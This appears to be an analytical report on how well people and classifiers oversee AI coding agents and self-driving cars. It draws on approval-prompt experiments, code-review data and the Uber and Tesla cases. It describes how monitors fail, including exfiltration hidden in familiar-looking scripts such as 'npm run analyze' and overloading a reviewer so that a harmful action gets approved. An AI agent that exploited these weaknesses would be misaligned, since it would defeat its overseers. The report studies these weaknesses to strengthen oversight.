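The most direct evidence on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the company announced that a classifier would take over most approval decisions from users on several plans, and supported the change with an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

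Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment made for the study instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

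The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

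Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers added very little to the classifier. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation and the vigilance decrement would both produce such a decline. But testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Part of the decline may therefore be because quick clickers made up more of the testers who reached 50 prompts.

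The experiment probably underestimates how careful developers are with their own systems, because the testers had no data to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would hurt anyone. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The size of these effects is unclear, but developers with three times the testers' detection rate would still catch only 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half of the classifier's share.

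The choice of commands may matter more. Anthropic designed its classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, and the experiment tested clearly dangerous commands. It included no errors that only someone familiar with the project would recognise, such as a harmless-looking command that updates the wrong customer's records. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how much of the classifier's advantage comes from better judgement and how much from blocking more readily.

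Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and promotes the classifier as a way to let the agent work longer without interruption. In a 2026 post, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier.

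### A browser game with many threats

People did much better in a browser game that asked them to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Some players caught threats by refusing nearly everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt.

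About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, while Anthropic's testers saw one threat among dozens of prompts. From Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, we would expect the testers to miss a larger share, but rarity can't explain the whole difference. Wolfe's searchers still caught 70% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, far more than the testers did. The searchers and the game's players knew what to look for, whereas the testers had a coding job to do and weren't told to look for danger. The commands also differed. The comparison therefore suggests that people can recognise many dangerous commands when that is their only task, but it doesn't show how often they do so at work.

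scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* describes a one-minute game in which players missed more threats towards the end. The game's creator acknowledges that the stress of the clock running out may have caused this. Because of that possibility and the game's short length, the result is poor evidence of fatigue over a working day.

Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, but 35% of commands that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has saved under that name. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and 65% of players approved the command even though the log above the prompt displayed the script.

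Players missed the three threats hidden in scripts with familiar names 52.5% of the time. If half of an agent's dangerous commands were obviously destructive and half were hidden in scripts, reviewers with the players' detection rates would catch 68% of them. If a better agent stopped issuing the obvious ones, reviewers would catch only 47.5% of the rest, even if they paid as much attention as before.

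### Commands, plans and the unit of review

Anthropic also reports that, in normal use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a task.

Neither the 97% approval rate for commands nor the 39% figure for plans measures what share of errors users catch. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were acceptable, and users who have already corrected a plan should find fewer commands to object to. Rejecting a plan can also be a way to ask for a different approach, so it doesn't prove that users inspect plans well. But because the testers missed so many dangerous commands, users probably approve at least some commands without checking them. The rejected plans show that the same users do object when they get something they can judge.

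A plan is easier to judge because it arrives once per task instead of dozens of times, and it describes what the agent intends in terms that the user can compare with the original request. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers' most common reason for stepping in, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. Command prompts also tend to give little information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. Products offer more informative displays mainly for plans and file edits.

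Reviewers can't judge some prompts from the text alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, analysed 290 user reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Plans have the same weakness, because a user who sees "run the bundle analyser" in a plan has no more reason to object than a player who sees "npm run analyze" in a prompt. The agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Plan review is therefore better at catching misunderstandings than harmful details in the execution, which need some other check.

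The choice of unit also changes what an audit rate means. If a user approves one plan and the agent then runs 80 commands without asking, the audit rate is 100% of plans and 0% of commands. A company that asks users to approve plans instead of individual commands might catch more misunderstandings with far fewer interruptions. But it would need to say which unit it counts, or its audit rate would look unchanged even though users no longer review individual commands.

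A company also can't assume that people who check one kind of output carefully will be equally careful with another. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, approved several kinds of sensitive action less readily. A diff may give them something concrete to check, or cautious people may be more likely to read diffs.

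### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

It is harder to establish whether habituation also occurs over months of ordinary work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it on GitHub, where developers store code and review pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents and who together wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

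Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Most of the other reviews contained only comments and were not rejections. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

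The results have three possible interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have approved more of it because their backlogs were growing. Or they may have examined it less closely because earlier pull requests had caused no trouble.

The simplest alternative explanations don't explain the rise in approvals of agents' code well. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more of them because there was less to check in each. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient towards everyone. In the same repositories, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts. This could mean the reviewers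 had changed, but the agents may all have improved over the same period.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. They argue that if only trust had changed, reviewers would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who reads every line of a flawless pull request has little to comment on. Reviewers who have good reason to trust an agent may also sensibly spend less time on its work, as they would under Lijo's formula for checking time.

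The time taken doesn't settle the question either. The median delay between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting for a reviewer to start. The delay could have grown because reviewers had more work, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

The study did not directly measure code quality. The agents received updates during 2025, so their code may well have improved. Higher trust would have been reasonable if the share of defective pull requests among those approved had stayed the same or fallen, but a rise would have meant that reviewers were missing more. Approvals and comments alone are not enough to tell which happened. That would require following approved code after it was merged or placing known errors in the queue.

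### When more review catches less

If each review uses up some attention, harmless requests can leave a reviewer with too little for dangerous ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions a coding agent might take. Turan chose many that were hard to judge and labelled 83 actions as dangerous, meaning they needed human approval or had to be blocked. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to one simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

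The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After C reviews, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. The chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is therefore

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that should go to the reviewer.

| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Best share to send | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if all are sent |
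|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When C is 25 and the reviewer receives all 125 actions, reliability falls to 20% by the 65th review and stays there for the rest of the queue. Raising the threshold removes actions with low risk scores from the queue, so more of the dangerous ones arrive while the reviewer is still reliable. But if the threshold is too high, too many dangerous actions run without any review. The decline in reliability also implies that someone could deliberately overload a reviewer to get a harmful action approved.

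Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything looks far too generous, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Their refusal rate later fell to 5%, which gives some support to the idea that detection declines with the number of prompts, but not to this particular curve. Turan's labels for the actions are also open to dispute. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately with one another, and their majority matched the labels for 74% of the actions.

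Even if the curve is right, there are remedies besides sending fewer actions. With C at 25, five reviewers could take 25 actions each and catch every dangerous one. The total reviewing time would be the same if they had other work in between. The simulation also includes no breaks, though a half-hour break helped Mackworth's observers. And if reviewers could handle the riskiest actions first, the harmless ones wouldn't tire them before the important decisions. A company can arrange this order when it reviews actions after they take effect, but not when an agent needs each approval before it can continue.

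The simulation also doesn't support cutting reviews at random. The benefit it shows comes from sparing the reviewer the actions that look least risky. If a company drops actions at random, the remaining ones are as likely to be dangerous as before, and each skipped review would have had at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action. With C at 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly through the queue, full review lets 52% of them through, slightly less than in Turan's ordering, while reviewing a random 64% of actions lets 59% through.

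## Code review when AI output grows faster than reviewers

Software development provides the best measurements of how growing AI output affects human review. Platforms such as GitHub record who opened and reviewed each pull request, what the reviewers wrote and when it was merged. They also record many reversals, because undoing a change usually takes another pull request. These records don't show whether a reviewer read the code before approving it, or whether the code caused an outage a year later.

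### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened, using company records covering 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

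Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. More developers were also submitting code, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, which left each with about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

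The audit rate fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%, and the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also distinguished reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals. Reviews with a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%.

The table combines these shares with the growth in volume. It shows roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, assuming the earlier shares apply to that period.

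| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers may silently approve good code after reading it carefully, and it's impossible to tell from the records whether they did so or had become habituated.

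In 2025, the time within which 90% of the company's pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours, then fell. For pull requests that received a written comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Careful review was therefore still slower than before. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests went through careful review, and the company had started approving some automatically after an AI review.

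Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-authored code less attention than other code. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no such increase. Each AI-authored change may therefore take more effort to review, adding to the work created by the greater volume of code.

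### What the company counted

The company counted every merged pull request equally, whether an engineer had spent an hour reviewing it or nobody had looked at it. It could therefore meet its goal while its audit rate fell by 21 percentage points, and the headline number would not show the fall.

This doesn't prove that the target caused the loss of review. Output rose by only about 10% around the announcement, and most of the growth came as individual developers adopted AI tools and used them more. A company with the same tools and no target might also have run short of reviewers, and He and colleagues had no second company for comparison. They also found little sign that developers had inflated the count. Pull requests grew larger, whereas splitting work into more pieces would have made them smaller. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers seem to have produced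 more code, although the study didn't measure how useful it was.

By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who submitted pull requests, or about $19 per pull request. At the $45 an hour used earlier, $19 would buy 26 minutes of review, though an experienced engineer costs more. A company that can spend this much on each pull request can probably also pay for some review, but a target based only on merged work gives managers little reason to do so.

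### Whether the lost review was needed

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. To see whether AI-authored changes needed more repairs, they checked what developers did in the week after merging one. Developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other pull requests. But they also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The remaining difference was small enough to be chance, and the same was true after two weeks.

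These results support the view that the company didn't need the human review it lost. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or the code may have contained fewer errors. Developers may also have skipped human review mainly for safe changes. If human review had been preventing a large share of serious faults, a ninefold rise in unreviewed changes might have caused enough failures for the company to notice.

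But the expected rise in reverts is small. Suppose 3% of pull requests contain a fault that would later lead to a revert, and that reviewers who write comments catch half of these faults while silent approvals catch none. Effective coverage then nearly halves, from 19.5% (half of 39%) to 10.5% (half of 21%), but the share of pull requests merged with such a fault rises only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Reverts therefore rise by about a ninth, which a slightly better coding model could cancel out. The revert rate might stay flat even if careful human review worked well.

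The comparison of follow-up fixes tests whether AI-authored code needs more repairs than other code. It provides little evidence about the effect of losing review, because AI-authored and other pull requests were about equally likely to get human review. If weaker review let more faults through in both, the difference between them could stay at zero.

The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been fixing more new faults, or they may have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. Without data from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell which.

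Counting reverts also misses harm that takes a long time to appear. A missing permission check can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. By then, other code may depend on the faulty change, so engineers will probably write a new fix instead of undoing it. Reviewers also learn how a system works by reading other people's changes. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), one developer called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". If engineers lose that understanding, they may take longer to repair the next outage, but the loss won't appear in the number of reverts.

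He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. Their evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it doesn't show that the human review was unnecessary.

#### Data that would decide

The most direct test would be a randomised trial. A company could exempt a random half of its lower-risk pull requests from human review, keep automated review for all of them, and count the faults that appear later in each half. If 3% of the changes without human review and 1.5% of those with it turned out to be faulty, about 1,500 pull requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company in the study handled about 7,000 pull requests a month on average. Detecting the rise from 2.4% to 2.7% in a before-and-after comparison would take about 53,000 in each period, and the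 result would be hard to interpret if the coding model had changed in the meantime.

Harms that are rare and slow to appear require larger trials and longer follow-up. If serious security flaws were a tenth as common, each group would need about 16,000 pull requests, and the company might have to wait years for some of the flaws to surface.

A company could also estimate the value of review from records of known defects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal for AI developers to record how severe each defect was, how long it took to discover and how much human and automated review the code had received. The company would also need to know how many changes received each kind of review and how risky those changes were. Otherwise, careful review could look harmful because people reserve it for difficult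 code.

To measure lost understanding directly, which neither method would do, a company could compare how long engineers take to diagnose faults in code with and without human review, or use comprehension audits, in which developers explain their work to an auditor.

### Review rates in open-source AI projects

Public code can show whether other projects have also reduced human review. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation.

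By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests contained traces that AI coding tools leave, such as a line crediting Claude Code. This is a minimum for AI use because many tools leave no traces. The pull requests without detected AI use therefore include some that developers wrote with AI.

Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had at least 300 pull requests merged in one of the quarters. They call these accounts "fleet operators" and describe them as using automation to submit large numbers of changes. But they selected the accounts by volume alone and didn't establish whether these accounts ran AI agents. The table shows the share of pull requests from June 2026 that received a human review.

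| Source of the pull request | Every pull request counts equally | Repositories weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Detected AI use | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| High-volume accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% |

The second column averages the review rates of repositories, weighted by their number of regular contributors. Suppose one repository has ten regular contributors and 100 merged pull requests, 90% of them reviewed, while another has one regular contributor and 900 merged pull requests, 10% of them reviewed. The average review rate is 18% if every pull request counts equally, but 83% if repositories are weighted by contributors.

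With contributor weighting, the gap in review rates between pull requests with and without detected AI use disappears. High-volume accounts still have a much lower review rate than others, though the difference shrinks. When every pull request counts equally, the rate for these accounts falls from about 50% in early 2024 to 20%. Contributor weighting shows no clear decline, with a rate between 37% and 45% in early 2024 and 44% in June 2026. Among repositories active in every quarter studied, the unweighted rate for these accounts was also about 44% in June 2026, so most of the fall to 20% came from repositories that weren't active throughout.

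The unweighted figures are closer to an audit rate, while the weighted ones better reflect what a typical contributor experiences. Together they suggest that unreviewed output is concentrated in a few very busy repositories, and that most projects still review about the same share as before. That concentration matters more as volume grows. High-volume accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

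Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per changed line. The rate fell from 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026 for pull requests without detected AI use and 1.44 for those with it. But the average reviewed pull request had grown from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it, so comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1, in both groups. This is close to the 22% fall that Yu and colleagues found among reviewers of agents' code. The fall per line is the better measure if people need to read all the extra code, but it exaggerates the loss of attention if much of that code is in files that a tool generated automatically.

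Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found a much larger gap in open-source pull requests from 2025. When a person submitted work done with an AI agent, 79% of the merged pull requests had received no review or comment from anyone else, compared with about 20% for work submitted without an agent. Only 83 of 4,751 pull requests from agents' own accounts were merged without a human response.

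The contrast between the two kinds of AI work may partly reflect how Gao and colleagues counted feedback. When a developer asks an agent for a change, the developer's comments count as outside feedback if the agent opens the pull request, but not if the developer opens it. Gao and colleagues also suggest that people may use agents mostly for easy tasks, which need less discussion, but they didn't adjust for task difficulty. The 79% figure shows that a lot of AI-assisted code enters popular projects without a recorded second opinion, but not how much of it would have received one if people had written it alone.

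### Whether AI reviewers relieve the load

AI review tools could reduce reviewers' load by finding simple errors before a person looks at the code. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But 56% said that keeping up with review volume had become harder since developers began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier.

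Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. If the tools had relieved the load, developers who used them more should have had less difficulty. People who had used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. The tools may not have caused this, because some interviewees said they had turned to AI when they could no longer cope with the volume.

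The survey can't show how these developers would have managed without AI reviewers, because only 1% of respondents had no experience with AI review. About 9% of the people contacted gave usable answers, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

Total review time can rise even when each review gets faster. If AI cuts the time per review by 20% while the number of pull requests doubles, total review time rises by 60%. AI reviewers also create some extra work. Among respondents who had dealt with AI-generated comments, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, so people still had to look for errors themselves.

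Many reviewers are also less thorough than they want to be. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%. But 71% said their reviews now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent. If AI tools reliably catch small errors, this is a better use of reviewers' time, and it could explain some of the fall in comments on individual lines without reviewers being less careful.

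*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) tracks 689 open-source maintainers before and after they adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests automatically, and compares them with maintainers who hadn't adopted it. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly. Most of these accounts ran simple rule-based programs, so this last result is weak evidence about AI agents.

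Xu and colleagues suggest that quick feedback encourages people to submit more changes, which uses up the time saved. But submissions from people jumped in the first month after adoption and later fell below the comparison group's level, so the effect may not last. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool. If some adopted it because their projects were getting busier, their workload would have grown anyway.

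When Newman and colleagues asked which changes to the review process had helped most, respondents most often chose having authors check their own work, by hand or with an AI tool, before asking anyone else to review it. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't establish that self-checking reduces the number of errors that get past review. But self-checking would return some of the work to the people who submit the code, whose numbers are more likely than reviewers' to grow with the volume of code.

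## Competition for speed and the removal of human supervisors

Managers at the software company in the previous section set their own output target. Competition can create similar pressure from outside, because a company that reviews less can offer faster and cheaper work than its rivals, at least until its errors become expensive.

### Why two firms might both cut

Suppose two firms sell similar AI agents, and people at both firms review everything the agents do. Either firm could cut its audits to deliver faster and charge less. The table gives a firm's yearly profit for each combination of choices. The figures are invented for illustration.

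| | Rival keeps full audits | Rival cuts audits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps full audits | 10 | 5 |
| Firm cuts audits | 13 | 8 |

Suppose two rival firms with the same payoffs each choose whether to keep full audits or cut them. If its rival keeps full audits, a firm earns 10 by doing the same and 13 by cutting. If its rival cuts, the firm earns 5 by keeping its audits and 8 by cutting. Cutting earns 3 more in both cases, so both firms cut and each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their audits. A cut gains the firm 3 but costs its rival 5 in lost business. Once both have cut, neither has a speed advantage, and both have more escaped errors to pay for.

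Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm's incentive to cut its audit rate doesn't depend on its audit results, so it may cut the rate even when the results show that its agent still makes too many mistakes. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued more generally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they otherwise would.

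The example assumes that full audits are worth their cost. If the agents rarely made costly mistakes, two firms that both cut audits might earn 12 each, and competition would only have removed wasteful review. To tell the two situations apart, we can ask whether the firms would welcome a rule that made both keep full audits. With the figures in the table they would, because the rule would raise each firm's profit from 8 to 10. If they could earn 12 each without audits, they would oppose it. The profit figures in both cases exclude harm to other people.

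### Liability, insurance and customers

A law that makes firms pay for the harm their agents cause can make keeping audits more profitable than cutting them. Suppose a firm that cuts its audits expects to pay L more a year in damages. If its rival keeps its audits, the firm earns 13 − L by cutting and 10 by keeping its own. If the rival cuts, the firm earns 8 − L by cutting and 5 by keeping. Keeping the audits is therefore better in both cases if L is more than 3. If L is only 2, both firms still cut and each earns 6, so the law compensates some victims but doesn't restore any audits.

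An insurer can achieve the same effect by charging firms without full audits more than 3 extra a year. But it would need to check firms' detection rates as well as their audit rates.

Customers who demand audits move their business from a firm that cuts them to one that doesn't. If a firm that cuts alone loses business worth 4 to its rival, it earns 9 instead of 13, and the rival earns 9 instead of 5. A firm then earns more by keeping its audits, whether its rival keeps them (10 against 9) or cuts them (9 against 8). This works only if customers can find out which firm still audits.

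Firms that compete for years can also deter each other from cutting audits. Suppose each keeps its audits until it discovers that the other has cut, and then cuts for good. The firm that cuts first gains 3 a year until its rival finds out, and loses 2 a year from then on. With these figures, it should keep its audits if it values profit at the time of discovery at least 60% as much as profit today. A firm that expects to run out of money before anyone notices will probably cut anyway. Earlier discovery makes cutting less attractive, which is a reason to let outsiders see how much a firm reviews. Askell and colleagues list greater openness to oversight as one of their strategies for helping AI companies cooperate.

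### Uber's second operator

For years, companies developing self-driving cars have had trained operators ride in the cars and take over when the cars make mistakes. The companies remove these operators in stages as the cars improve. Uber reduced this supervision about five months before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes that decision and the crash.

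Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person. Neither reason concerned how well the software drove, so the change looks like a cut made to save money.

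Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, so Uber was not forced to match a cut its rivals had already made. It was in the position of the firm that cuts alone and hopes to earn 13.

The software still had serious gaps. It didn't allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. When it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which made the path hard to predict. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber's own software waited one second before braking hard, and it would not brake merely to soften a crash. In an emergency, the car therefore depended on its single operator.

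That operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but she looked up only about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Long runs without trouble make people complacent. They also reveal less about the software than they seem to, because an operator could have stepped in on any of those trips, so the record reflects the car and its supervisor together. To learn how the car would do alone, a company has to count how often people took over and work out what would have happened if they hadn't.

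Uber could also have used the operator-facing camera in each car to measure how well its operators paid attention. But managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. Uber couldn't tell from these checks how common phone use was, so although an operator supervised every minute of driving, it had little idea how often operators would detect a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

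The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It also found that removing the second operator had taken away a safeguard and given the remaining one more to do. A colleague working on a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian, but having someone in the next seat would probably have deterred the operator from watching television for forty minutes at the wheel.

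Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, with two operators in each car and a camera system that alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Cutting operators had given it more test cars for about five months. One crash can't show that the decision was unwise, since a careful company can be unlucky. Better evidence is that Uber relied on operators without checking whether they were watching.

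### Tesla and Waymo without drivers

Robotaxi companies have since removed the human supervisor from the car in many cities. Alphabet's Waymo operates in 14 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). Tesla has a strong reason to catch up because it promised in 2025 that its service would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026.

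Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that by September 2026 it had removed them from most of its operations. The exception is the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit rules still require a monitor. The presence of a monitor therefore depends partly on state law, as it would in the two-firm game if only one state penalized firms for cutting supervision. California's rule may be too strict, but it keeps monitors in the cars regardless of what Tesla's rivals do.

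Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, presented the fleet's first million unsupervised miles as evidence of safety, and the company said there had been no notable incidents up to July 2026. The fleet drove about 620,000 of those miles in roughly six weeks, after Tesla had removed most of the human monitors. Those later miles can help justify keeping the monitors out, but not the original decision to remove them.

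A million miles is also a short record for the worst kinds of accident. If a certain kind of crash never happened in that distance, the 3/k rule puts its rate below three per million miles. Fatal crashes are far rarer than that even with human drivers, so the record can't show whether Tesla's cars cause more of them. Waymo has more than 200 million driverless miles, and the same rule would put the rate of a kind of crash that never happened in those miles below 0.015 per million. Waymo can use this record to defend expansion into a similar city, although, like Tesla, it had no such record when it removed its first drivers.

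Tesla's reported incidents are harder to interpret than its mileage. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, relaying an analysis by the news site Electrek, counts 36 robotaxi reports to the federal road safety regulator, up from 22 in July. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a later article in Turkish, gives 43, with a median speed of about one mile per hour. It also covers eight crashes of Tesla's new Cybercab. Of these, the two that caused injuries happened in tests with a driver aboard, and the four without a driver caused light damage at most.

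This doesn't mean that drivers make the cars more dangerous, because Tesla keeps its driverless cars at low speeds and off motorways, while one of the cars with a test driver crashed at about 85 km/h. Low speed is a good reason for less supervision because it limits the harm from an error, but results at low speed can't justify driverless trips on faster roads. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) claims that the company's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage. If so, the sensible response on a trust ladder would be to restore some supervision.

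Bringing back safety drivers may be difficult. The Cybercab in public service has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla would have to change the car first. Remote staff can still help, and Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the car. In five of the reported incidents, a collision occurred after a remote operator took control, twice at about one mile per hour or less. UA.News notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators step in, so the share of interventions that end in a collision isn't publicly known.

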